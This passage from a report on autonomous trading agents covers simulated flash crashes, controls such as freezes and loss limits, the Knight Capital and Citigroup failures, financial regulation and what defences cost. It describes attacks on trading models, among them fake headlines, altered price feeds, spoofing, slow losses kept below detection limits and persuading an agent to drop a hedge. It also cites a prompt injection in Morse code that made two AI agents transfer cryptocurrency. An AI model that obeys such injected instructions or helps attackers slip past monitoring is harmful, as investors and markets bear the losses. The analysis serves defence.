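The researchers then gave the agents three controls. A freeze blocks new orders for ten minutes if the price falls unusually fast, by more than three times its typical one-minute move in calm trading. Hard limits cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost about $900, or 3% of the value of a full position. Corroboration makes an agent ignore a headline until another source confirms it. The table shows the average largest fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents.

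| Control | Fake headline | Smaller selling shock | Larger selling shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three agent controls | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

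Corroboration worked best against the headline but didn't help with the selling shocks, because the agents were reacting to prices in those. The hard limits stopped the agents from making the larger shock worse but were slower to help after the headline. An agent that sells on the news usually hasn't lost anything yet, so its loss limit doesn't stop the sale. With the hard limits alone, 6% of headline runs still ended in a flash crash.

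The freeze helped in all three cases. It could not prevent the outside seller's own effect on the price, but it stopped the agents from adding to it.

The exchange pause did not start in any of 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The reason is that the band moves with the average price. Suppose the price falls steadily by $D$ percent over four minutes. The five-minute average then covers one minute at the old price and four minutes of decline, so it has fallen by $0.4D$ percent. The price reaches the bottom of the band when

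$$100-D = 0.95\,(100-0.4D),$$

which gives a fall of about 8.1%. That is close to the 8.2% in the simulation. The price would also have to stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, and by then most of the agents had finished selling. The band itself slightly reduced the fall, since nobody could trade below it.

In the larger selling shock, the exchange paused trading twice per run on average. The pauses helped, but the agents still increased the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%. An exchange has to allow for large genuine price moves in every share its pauses cover, while a firm can set its own freeze to start much earlier. In the simulation, the freeze started after a fall of roughly 0.2% within a minute.

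### False halts and harmful stop-losses

A freeze this sensitive sometimes stops trading needlessly. In a calm hour with 400 agents, it started 0.6 times on average with the DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with the Gemini agents, whose own trades moved the price more. At ten minutes each, 2.4 halts would block new orders for 24 minutes of the hour. Raising the threshold from three typical moves to five reduced the halts to 0.2 and 1.5. Together with the hard limits, the looser freeze still kept the fall in every shock within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents.

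A real share would probably trigger false halts too. For the $141 share, which typically moves 11 cents in a minute, the freeze would start after a fall of 33 cents. If price moves followed a normal distribution, a fall that large would happen in about one minute out of 740, or once every two trading days. Large moves are more common in real prices than in a normal distribution, so false halts would probably be more frequent.

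The hard limits also restricted ordinary trading. The agents started with 300 shares and could hold no more than 300, so they couldn't buy when the price dipped. With both the freeze and the hard limits in place, the Gemini agents' trading in a calm hour fell from 9.8% of their holdings to 4.1%. Raising the cap to 600 shares restored it to 9.8%, with almost no loss of protection.

The effect of a loss limit depended heavily on what the agent did after reaching it. Many investors use a stop-loss, an order that sells automatically once the price has fallen to a set level. When the researchers replaced the halt with a stop-loss at the same 3%, the share lost more than half its value in 400 of 450 shocks. The first automatic sales lowered the price enough to trigger more sales, which triggered still more. The 50 exceptions may be the runs in which Luna agents faced the smaller selling shock.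 Falling prices alone don't make Luna sell, so the price would have fallen only 2.6%, short of the trigger.

Adding the freeze did not solve this, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. All 150 runs of the larger selling shock still collapsed.

Wang and Saxena conclude that a loss limit should stop an agent from trading, not make it sell its shares. Because a halt could leave investors holding a share whose true value has fallen, they tested an 8% drop in true value. Without controls, the agents pushed the price 10% to 11% below the new value, and their investors ended up 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With the freeze and hard limits, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value.

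This is good evidence that agents do better as a group when they halt, but weaker evidence for a single firm, which may gain by selling before everyone else. If most traders halt, the few who keep selling get a better price, so some firms may prefer a stop-loss even though it is dangerous when widely used.

### Separate clocks and other assumptions

The agents in the main test all took four minutes to decide, so most of their sales came within the same four minutes. When each agent had its own decision time, between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a flash crash in 13% of headline runs, down from 100%. With 600 agents, the figure was 97%. Varying the decision times therefore raises the number of agents needed for a crash but doesn't rule one out.

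Splitting orders had a similar effect. With 200 agents, selling in four equal parts prevented every headline crash, but with 400 or more, every run still crashed. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents were enough to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the 150,000 agent-run accounts the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, although those 1,500 would all have to hold the same share and react in the same way.

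The simulation has one stock, one hour of trading and no order book. Its value traders always know the true price and never run out of money, so a halted agent can rely on the price recovering. In a real crash, buyers may leave the market, and a firm that stops trading may have to wait much longer for a recovery. The controls also apply to all the agents at once, so the results don't show how much one firm would gain from adding a freeze if its competitors had none.

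Using fixed probabilities instead of live models seems to have mattered less. In 15 extra headline runs, the researchers had Luna make a fresh decision for each agent during the ten minutes after the headline. Nine of the ten runs with 200 agents crashed, as did all five runs with 400. These results were the same as with the fixed probabilities.

### Knight Capital: a limit that blocked nothing

On August 1, 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its own software, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

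Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Before Knight launched a new service, a technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying over new code. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new service accidentally activated that code. The old code no longer counted the shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete.

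In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up holding $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short.

An order-size limit would have helped little, because the trades averaged only about 100 shares each. A limit on the total position would have worked. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected it to the system that sent orders. At the average pace that morning, the position would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

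Knight's other safeguards failed as well. Its price limit allowed orders up to 9.5% away from the market price and did not apply to the 212 orders because they arrived before trading opened. Staff had to spot problems themselves on the main monitoring screen, which didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Ninety-seven automatic emails mentioned the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

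Knight also had no procedure for shutting the router down. Staff tried to repair it while it was still trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off the old code on those servers too. The SEC suggests that Knight also lacked a simple control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This comparison would not have required any knowledge of the cause.

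### Citigroup: limits set too high

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of European shares to offset a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for their value, creating an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what each control stopped.

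| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Original mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the error and cancelled the order, about 14 minutes after placing it. European share prices fell sharply for a few minutes, and the bank lost $48 million. The loss would probably have been far larger if the bank's execution program had not been spreading the sales over the whole day.

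Citigroup's main hard block stopped any order above $2 billion in a single company. The intended orders averaged about $166,000, so the limit was about 12,000 times their size. The mistaken orders averaged $1.3 billion, and most of them passed. In London, the bank had no hard block on the total value of a group of orders, although its New York desk had used one since 2013. A block set at New York's level of $4 billion would have stopped the whole $444 billion group.

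The order system did show the trader 711 warnings, most of them from soft blocks, in a window that displayed 18 at a time. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without having to scroll down. The warning about the order's total value should have been the most useful, but a price feed was unavailable, so the warning showed only that the system couldn't calculate the figure. For the same reason, the box the trader used to check the order showed the 58 million the trader expected. An attacker who can interrupt a feed might disable a limit in the same way, so a limit that lacks the data it needs should block the order.

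Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved too far from its level when the order was placed. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and never reviewed it. The FCA found that the 5% threshold would have stopped more of the selling. Most of the selling might still have gone through, because the main European index fell only about 4%.

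The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the Bank of England's supervisor of large financial firms, adds that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time but had not tested how a mistaken order would pass through all of them. The two regulators fined the bank a total of £61.6 million.

### Losses that stay within every limit

Knight and Citigroup both built up positions that were plainly wrong. An attacker can avoid such obvious errors by causing many ordinary trades that each lose a little.

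Suppose a firm trades 1,000 of the $141 shares every five minutes, 78 times a day, and closes each position before opening the next. Its model is right 53% of the time, which earns an average of about $920 a day before trading costs. Luck makes the daily result vary by about $2,170 either way. If an attacker alters the data so that the model is right only half the time, the average profit disappears. But orders keep their usual size and price, the firm never holds more than 1,000 shares, and a daily loss limit of $10,000 would almost never trigger.

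The firm can still find the problem by comparing its results with what it expected. If daily results vary by $\sigma$ and the attack costs $\Delta$ a day, the shortfall reaches two standard errors after about

$$n=\left(\frac{2\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

days. In this example that is 22 trading days, or about a month, by which time the attack has cost around $20,000. A model that was right two-thirds of the time, like those in the 2021 feed-tampering experiment, would normally earn so much more that the firm could notice within a day or so. The models with the smallest advantage over guessing are therefore also the ones an attacker can weaken for longest without being noticed.

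Monitoring the share of forecasts that predict a rise can reveal an attack sooner than monitoring profits and losses. The 2021 attack made networks forecast a rise more than 90% of the time, when about half would be normal. If forecasts were independent, an untouched model would predict 18 or more rises in a set of 20 forecasts only about once in 5,000 sets. But an attacker could keep the share normal by forcing rises at some times and falls at others.

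Limits on totals over days or weeks also help when the damage builds up through small trades. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps*, a summary of guidance from the EU's markets regulator, lists cumulative checks among its expectations, to prevent anyone from avoiding a limit by splitting an order. A cumulative loss limit eventually caps the damage, but one tight enough to catch a slow attack early will also stop a sound strategy during an ordinary run of bad luck.

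Some losses get past a limit because it measures the wrong thing. In an options example from Wang and Saxena, an agent sells someone the right to sell it 100 shares at $100 each, and buys the right to sell 100 shares itself at $95. It receives $100 for the pair and can lose at most $400, because the option it bought covers any fall below $95. If an attacker persuades it to leave out that option, the possible loss rises to $9,900. A limit on the number of contracts or the money paid for them wouldn't catch the change. To catch it, the firm would have to calculate the worst possible loss on the whole position before sending the order.

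Options also give an attacker a direct way to profit. Few people trade any one contract, so an attacker who has learned an agent's rules can publish news that triggers its next order and then take the other side. Each loss is small and looks like an ordinary bad trade. Wang and Saxena suggest that agents vary the timing and size of their orders to make their rules harder to learn, but they did not test this.

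## What do financial rules require, and which defences do they help or hinder?

Financial rules require trading firms to limit their orders, monitor their algorithms and keep records, all of which help when someone fools a model. But none of the main US, EU, UK and Indian rules on algorithmic trading requires a firm to test whether false inputs can fool its model. The rules can also slow defences that need frequent retraining, because each new version may need testing and approval.

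### What each set of rules demands

| Rules | Who they cover | Main demands | Manipulated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Market Access Rule | Brokers with access to an exchange | Order and credit limits, yearly review | Not covered |
| EU RTS 6 and its UK version | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | Testing, approval, limits, monitoring, kill switch, yearly self-assessment | Not covered by name |
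| US bank guidance on models | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Validation, monitoring, documentation (not binding) | Only the general quality of inputs |
| India's rules for retail algorithms | Brokers and sellers of algorithms | Registration, order tags, secure access | Not covered |

The US Market Access Rule dates from 2010, and Knight Capital broke it in 2012. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker must reject any order that would take it or a customer over a preset credit or capital threshold. It must also reject orders that appear to be mistakes, either because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier orders. The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them annually. The broker chooses the limits. The rule doesn't require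 anyone to test an algorithm before using it, so it doesn't hinder retraining.

FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, lists brokers' common failings in its guide *Market Access Rule*. Some brokers could not explain why they had chosen their limits, some left certain types of order out of their price checks, and some relied on another company's controls without understanding them. FINRA also recommends that price checks have substitute data, such as the last trade or the previous day's close, for when the current best prices are unavailable. This might have helped Citigroup, whose most important warning failed because a price feed was down. However, the substitute is meant for missing data, so a false price that arrives on time would not trigger it.

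The Market Access Rule protects brokers and markets more than customers. A customer whose LLM agent trades through a broker benefits from the broker's limits, but a credit limit may still let the agent lose everything in the account.

RTS 6, an EU regulation from 2017, goes much further. Its chapter on the resilience of trading systems covers the whole life of an algorithm. Before deploying or substantially updating an algorithm, a firm must test it away from live trading and get authorisation from a person chosen by senior management. The firm must also set limits at launch on the algorithm's orders, its positions, and the number of markets and instruments it trades. Once the algorithm is running, staff must monitor it in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. They must also be able to cancel all its open orders at once.

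Each year, the firm has to assess its systems and test them with twice the highest number of messages it handled in the previous six months. The test shows whether the systems can cope with heavy message traffic, but not whether a few misleading messages could fool the model. RTS 6 also requires yearly simulated cyberattacks. These might reveal that an intruder could alter the data feed, but a firm could pass them without learning how its model responds to altered prices.

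RTS 6 doesn't explicitly mention AI, as the law firm Macfarlanes points out. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), addressed AI in a February briefing for national supervisors, which also covers governance, testing, outsourcing and pre-trade controls. Macfarlanes reports that ESMA now expects firms to consider how AI influences their algorithms in the yearly self-assessment. The briefing isn't binding, and it was slow to arrive. Deloitte traces it to a review that followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic shares, which a mistaken Citigroup order caused nearly four years before the briefing.

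The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable protection against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and some insurance pricing, but not trading.

Britain has its own version of RTS 6. In August 2025 the FCA published a review of firms that trade with their own money. The FCA emphasised that the review did not introduce new rules, according to Charles Russell Speechlys. Most of the firms understood their obligations, but the law firm CMS reports that their compliance varied significantly, even allowing for differences in size and complexity.

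US banks have separate guidance for their models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the earlier guidance in April, recommends that people independent of a model's developers check its design, data and results, usually before the bank first uses it. The guidance covers poor-quality inputs but not deliberately manipulated ones. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving", so it covers a bank's price predictor but not its LLM trading agent. Regulators plan to ask for information about such systems, according to KPMG (2026).

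India's market regulator, SEBI, set rules for retail investors' algorithms in a February 2025 circular, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*. Exchanges register the algorithms and tag their orders, so they can switch off a faulty algorithm without stopping the others. Secure logins and fixed network addresses make it harder for an intruder to take over an account, but don't protect the market data the algorithm reads. If users can't see how an algorithm works, its provider has to register it again, with a new research report, whenever its logic changes. This could seriously hinder frequent updates if retraining counts as a change of logic.

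### Required controls that nobody built

The rules help most by requiring limits that work whatever the cause of a bad order. A firm might otherwise put off building a kill switch, since it costs money and may go unused for years. RTS 6 also requires firms to record each material change to their trading software, when it was made, who made it and who approved it. After an attack, these records help a firm find the last version it trusted and return to it.

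But a legal requirement doesn't guarantee a working control. Knight and Citigroup were both subject to rules on trading controls when their systems failed. Wang and Saxena found that none of the 15 published agent designs they rated had the controls that market rules require. They also cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked either kill switches for their AI models or procedures for reporting failures.

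The published designs are research projects, so publishing them may not have broken any rule. The obligations usually fall on whoever trades or provides access to the market. A person who downloads an agent and connects it to a brokerage account may therefore be using software that nobody has tested to the standard RTS 6 sets for investment firms.

### How long does it take to approve a better defence?

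Some defences, such as Nehemya and colleagues' detectors, need retraining every few weeks. If each new version needs a long review, it could be out of date before the firm uses it.

RTS 6 requires authorisation for a "substantial update" but doesn't define the term. Retraining the same network on a few more weeks of data might not count, but adding a detector or switching to adversarial training probably would. For a detector, the answer may also depend on what it does. According to the law firm Linklaters, ESMA's briefing links the risks of algorithmic trading to the features of an order that a computer decides. A detector that can block or shrink an order is therefore probably part of the trading algorithm, but one that only alerts a person may not be.

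The table lists the steps of one update, from the attack to the new model. The sources give few durations, and none for the steps that matter most here.

| Step | What the rules require | Known duration |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the attack | EU and UK: real-time monitoring | Alert within 5 seconds of a relevant event; none for an attack that looks like normal trading |
| Stop trading | EU and UK: ability to cancel all open orders immediately | About 14 minutes at Citigroup and 45 at Knight, both accidents |
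| Retrain the model | EU and UK: a record of material changes | None |
| Test it | EU and UK: separate test environment, plus a check that it works with the exchange's systems after a material update | None |
| Approve it | EU and UK: a person chosen by senior management. US banks: validation, usually before first use | None |
| Deploy it | EU and UK: preset limits on orders and positions | None |

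None of these rules sets a minimum time for testing or approval. A firm could in principle complete the process in a day if the right people were available, while a slow firm could take months. Nobody seems to have published how long it takes in practice, so it is unclear whether regulation makes retraining too slow.

A firm can start one update before finishing the last. Suppose it retrains a detector every week and each version takes two weeks to test and approve. After the first two weeks, a new version is ready every week, and the one in use is always between two and three weeks old. The review makes the detector older but leaves no gap in protection. However, the firm has to complete 52 reviews a year, which may be too many for a small firm.

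Firms may be able to shorten each review, because under RTS 6 the depth of a review should match the size of the change. A firm could have its retraining procedure approved once, including the data sources, the tests and the results a new model must achieve. Each later version would need only a short check that it had passed those tests. This seems consistent with the rule, but it isn't clear that every supervisor would accept it.

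US banks have more freedom. The Federal Reserve's guidance allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete if there is an urgent business need, as long as it considers extra controls such as tighter limits or closer monitoring. Replacing a model under attack seems a good example. The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software, such as a check that rejects prices outside a fixed range, so a bank can adjust that kind of defence without treating it as a new model.

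While the new version is under review, a firm can stop trading, trade in smaller amounts, or switch to a backup model that it has already tested and approved. A linear model would be a reasonable backup because Goldblum and colleagues found it harder to fool. If the firm prepares these options in advance, none of them requires emergency approval.

### Can a firm document a defence it can't explain?

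It may be unclear why a neural network that detects attacks raised an alarm, which makes the network harder to justify to a compliance department. But the rules don't require a full explanation of every decision. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. The Federal Reserve's guidance says that comparing a complex model with other models may be more practical than evaluating its theory.

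A useful record of a detector would include its recall and false positive rate, the attacks used to test it, the date of its training data and how the system responds to an alarm. A firm needs this information anyway to decide whether the detector works well. Adversarial training adds even less paperwork, because it replaces one neural network with another of the same size. The firm mainly has to explain why it accepted lower accuracy on genuine data.

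A detector bought from another company is harder to validate. The Federal Reserve's guidance notes that vendors may not reveal their code, data or methods, but still recommends validating their products. A US broker that uses the detector as one of the controls required by the Market Access Rule must also understand how it works and keep control of its settings.

Simple defences are easier to approve. For example, a rule that stops trading when two price feeds differ by more than two cents for ten seconds is easy to describe, and anyone can test it by altering one feed. The paperwork therefore gives firms a reason to compare feeds rather than use a detector, and the evidence so far also supports that choice.

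### Market makers who have to keep quoting

Many trading firms can respond to an alarm by not trading, but some market makers have agreed with an exchange to keep offering to buy and sell. Under RTS 8, the EU's rule on market-making agreements, a firm with a market-making strategy must quote on both sides for at least half of each day's continuous trading. Exchanges can ask for more. The London Stock Exchange, for example, asks for 90%.

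Suppose a detector checks the market once a minute and wrongly flags 5% of genuine inputs. After each alarm, the firm withdraws its quotes for $k$ minutes, and a new alarm restarts the $k$ minutes. If the alarms are independent, the firm quotes for a fraction $0.95^k$ of the day.

| Withdrawal after each alarm | Share of the day with quotes | Meets the EU's 50% | Meets London's 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
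| 1 minute | 95% | Yes | Yes |
| 10 minutes | 60% | Yes | No |
| 20 minutes | 36% | No | No |

With ten-minute withdrawals, the detector's false positive rate would have to be about 1% or lower to meet the 90% requirement. Quoting obligations therefore make it hard to use an inaccurate detector cautiously, but they leave ample time for short pauses.

RTS 8 also suspends the obligation in exceptional circumstances, which include extreme volatility, cyber sabotage and technical problems that prevent a firm from managing its risks. The exception specifically covers data feed problems, so a market maker should be able to withdraw if it finds that its feed has been altered. Misleading orders fit the exception less easily, because the feed is correctly reporting real orders. A firm would probably also need better evidence than one unexplained alarm.

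Market makers can often protect themselves without withdrawing. The exchange sets a minimum size for their quotes and a maximum gap between the buy and sell prices, and a firm that suspects an attack can move to both limits. In the earlier example from Spooner and Savani's model, a false price of 100.50 instead of 100 made the market maker buy at a rate of 104 times per session and sell at a rate of only 23. If the exchange allowed it to widen its quotes from 0.7 to 1.5 either side of the false price, those rates would fall to about 31 and 7, and its unwanted inventory would grow 70% more slowly.

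### What a defender may not do

A firm that responds to a spoofer with decoy orders would also be spoofing. For example, a spoofer might place a large false bid to make the firm's model forecast a rise, and the firm might place an equally large false offer to cancel out the effect. The US ban on spoofing has no exception for self-defence. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits orders that are likely to give a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, so an honest motive is no excuse there either.

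A firm that suspects spoofing may lawfully ignore the suspicious orders, cancel its own or trade less. It may also sell to the spoofer at the inflated price if it really wants to sell. Wang and Saxena's suggestion that agents vary the timing and size of their trades should be lawful too, because each order is genuine.

The same law limits how a firm can test its defences. The firm can't place misleading orders on a live exchange to see if they fool its own model, because they would also mislead other traders. It has to use recorded data, a simulator or an exchange's test system, which may not show how real traders would react. Tests with altered price feeds are easier to run lawfully because the firm can alter its own copy of the feed.

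EU and UK firms that arrange or execute trades professionally must have systems for detecting suspicious orders. Once they have reasonable grounds to suspect manipulation, they must notify the regulator without delay and without telling the suspect. RTS 6 also requires automatic surveillance of all trading through the firm's own systems, including its clients' trading. This surveillance does not cover orders sent to the exchange through other firms, but a firm can still report any it believes are manipulative.

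An alarm from a detector does not automatically amount to a reasonable suspicion. A firm that reported every alarm would send its regulator many useless reports, so a person or a second check has to select the credible ones. The reporting duty makes a detector more expensive to run, but it also gives the firm a reason to save the order data that would show what happened.

False inputs could make a firm's trading agent place and cancel orders in a way that misleads other traders. The firm could then be suspected of market manipulation even though it was the victim of an attack. Its records of inputs and decisions could help show that it did not intend the result.

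### Do the existing rules suffice?

In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins (2026) argued against a new system of rules for AI. Firms remain responsible for the results of the tools they use, and the SEC will not decide which models they may choose. But Atkins acknowledged that opaque models, errors repeated across an industry and access by "bad actors" could create new dangers. *SEC chair calls for industry collaboration on high-quality data standards* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that he came closer to the subject of adversarial attacks in November, when he warned that the technology depends entirely on the integrity of its inputs.

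There is a good case for this approach, since the required limits already work against attacks as well as accidents. Requiring a particular defence could also do harm, because attackers would know what to expect and firms might have to keep using the defence after researchers had broken it. If regulators had required one of the ten detectors of adversarial images that Carlini and Wagner defeated in 2017, firms might have had to maintain a control that attackers knew how to bypass.

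The Bank of England used to hold a similar view but has become more worried. In 2024, deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in *Engaging with the machine* that she did not think the Bank yet needed to change its approach of applying the same rules to every technology. According to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point.

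By April 2026 the Bank was running simulations of AI risks and planned to test for herding, in which many agents make the same trade. It rejected lawmakers' description of its approach as "wait-and-see", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In June Breeden said that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that people could not realistically approve every action an agent takes. Breeden added that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk operational tasks, though this could change quickly. Seers (2026) reports that the Bank is considering a kill switch that could limit or stop trading across a whole market.

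In November, Hall also warned that AI trading agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). The Bank of England added in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

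US politicians have asked similar questions. Wang and Saxena report that in June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent Atkins 13 questions about AI agents on brokerage platforms, including some about herding. The lawmakers also raised the accountability of AI developers, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

Most of these statements concern herding, where agents make the same mistake at the same time. Herding makes an attack more dangerous because one fake headline can move a whole market, and a market-wide kill switch could limit the damage. The switch would not help a single firm that loses a little on each of thousands of ordinary trades, and the existing rules don't help that firm much either.

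The present rules therefore seem adequate for stopping sudden, large errors, if firms follow them, but a firm can pass every required test without once giving its model a deliberately altered price or a fake news story. Regulators could close much of this gap by asking firms to attack their own models and record the results, while leaving each firm to choose its own defences. An obvious place to start is the yearly self-assessment, in which ESMA already asks firms to consider AI, although a detector that becomes outdated within weeks would need testing much more often.

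## When is a defence worth its cost, and to whom?

Nehemya and colleagues suggest that some traders may prefer to risk an attack rather than pay for a defence. They are probably right about a defence that halves the profit on every trade, because nobody has documented attacks nearly frequent enough to justify it. Their claim is weaker for cheap defences such as a second data feed, at least for large firms. It also doesn't account for the harm to other traders when one trader saves money on protection.

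### A break-even calculation

Suppose a model gains one unit when its forecast is right and loses one when it is wrong. With 68% accuracy, it earns an average of 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 units a trade. Retraining on attacked data lowers its accuracy to 59%, roughly as in the 2021 test, and its average earnings to 0.18 units a trade.

If an attacker reaches a share $q$ of all trades and each attacked trade loses $L$ units on average, the undefended model earns $0.36(1-q)-Lq$. Suppose the defended model earns 0.18 whether or not it is under attack. Writing $e$ for normal earnings without the defence and $d$ for earnings with it, the defence pays once $q$ exceeds

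$$q^*=\frac{e-d}{e+L}.$$

The table gives this break-even share for three sizes of loss. It also covers a defence that stops only half the attacks, and a model with a much smaller advantage, whose accuracy falls from 53% to 51.5%.

| Average result of a successful attack | 68% model, perfect defence | 68% model, defence stops half | 53% model, perfect defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns nothing | 50% | 67% | 50% |
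| Loses 1 unit | 13% | 23% | 2.8% |
| Loses 10 units | 1.7% | 3.4% | 0.3% |

The first row fits the 2021 attack best. A model that always forecasts a rise is right about half the time in a balanced market, so it earns nothing. The attacker would have to control half the firm's trades, or about 126 trading days a year, for retraining to be worth its cost. To make every trade lose, the attacker would need to know where the price was going or be able to move it. A ten-unit loss would require something bigger, such as an oversized order or a sale at the bottom of a crash caused by a hoax. If each loss were that large, just over four days of attacks a year would justify the defence.

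When attacks cause large losses, the 53% model breaks even at a much lower rate of attack, because its advantage is small and halving it gives up little. This assumes that the defence takes the same proportion of the advantage from every model. If it instead lowered every model's accuracy by the same nine percentage points, the 53% model would be right only 44% of the time, and no rate of attack could justify the defence.

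Trading fees apply equally to both versions, so they don't change the break-even share, but they can make the defended model unprofitable. With a fee of 0.05 units a trade, the undefended 53% model would make 0.01 units a trade and the defended one would lose 0.02.

The calculation also uses average losses and assumes a fixed rate of attack. A firm should defend itself sooner if a single attack could bankrupt it or if its defence would send the attacker to an easier target.

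A second data feed has a fixed price and doesn't make the model less accurate. In the earlier example, a firm trading 1,000 shares at a time needed about 22 trading days to notice an attack, which by then had cost it around $20,000. Suppose a second feed costs $1,000 a month and exposes the attack at once. It pays for itself if the chance of such an attack is above about 60% a year. For a firm that trades 20,000 shares at a time with the same profit per share, the threshold is only 3%. Going without the second feed may therefore be reasonable for the small firm, but probably not for the large one.

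### How often do attacks happen?

Misleading orders are the best-documented threat. In May 2026, a New York trader agreed to pay $200,000 to settle allegations by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator. According to Orrick's *CFTC fines trader $200K for alleged ‘spoofing’ in Treasury futures market* (2026), he allegedly spoofed about 50 times in 2019, mostly in one Treasury bond contract, to get other traders to deal with him in related futures and bonds. Bloomberg Law's *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing* (2026) adds that he neither admitted nor denied the claims. Banares's *CFTC Sanctions Colorado Trader for Futures Spoofing on CME* (2025) reports a September 2025 case in which spoof orders allegedly outnumbered genuine ones by five contracts to one.

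Enforcement cases are a poor guide to how often spoofing happens. *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation*, by Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman, cites a single lawsuit that alleged thousands of episodes in US Treasury futures in 2013 and 2014. Some accusations fail, and A&O Shearman's *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm* (2025) describes one that the regulator dropped for good after more than two years. These reports also don't establish whether the deceived traders were people or programs.

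The closest documented case of outsiders fooling a live trading algorithm involved two Norwegian day traders, who needed no machine learning. They worked out how an algorithm at the US broker Timber Hill reacted to certain trades. Police counted more than 2,200 orders in the year to March 2008, according to Financial Planning's *Norwegian Day Traders Arrested for Cracking Brokerage Algorithm*. Together the two earned about $67,000, or roughly $30 an order. A court convicted them of manipulation in 2010, but they won on appeal, and Norway's Supreme Court then cleared them, as Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* reports. They had argued that predicting an algorithm's reaction is not manipulation.

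In the four cases described earlier, hoaxes and hacked news accounts moved markets. Attackers have also stolen from live AI agents. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes how someone used a Morse code message to make two agents, Grok and Bankrbot, transfer cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000. That attack used hidden instructions to trigger a payment rather than a perturbation to change a forecast.

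There is no documented case of anyone using machine learning to build an attack on a live trading model. In 2021, Nehemya and colleagues knew of no attacks on high-frequency systems that trade on technical indicators, and none seems to have come to light since. There is also no published case of someone altering a price feed to fool a trading model.

Some attacks may have gone unreported. A change of 0.02% looks like an ordinary data error, and a firm that found such an attack would have little reason to publicise it. If each attack had a 5% chance of becoming public, there would be about an even chance that none of 14 attacks had been reported. But even several dozen attacks, spread across the world's trading firms, would leave the average firm's attack rate far below the break-even rates for retraining.

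Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research suggesting that AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy because prices have risen.

### One false input, many victims

On April 7, 2025, a false headline on social media said President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs. Within just over half an hour, US shares gained $2.4 trillion in value and lost it again. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, citing the Wall Street Journal, attributes the swing to misleading headlines that set off high-frequency trading.

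The story also gained false confirmation as it spread. Connecticut Public (2025) reports that an account with more than 850,000 followers posted it, analysts on CNBC discussed it, and Reuters then published it, citing CNBC. A trading agent that required reports from two news organisations would have accepted the headline, even though Reuters was only repeating CNBC.

Many programs also get their news from the same few suppliers. Fortune (2013) reported that Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters sold news in a form that trading algorithms could read directly. A false story in one of these services could reach all its subscribers at once.

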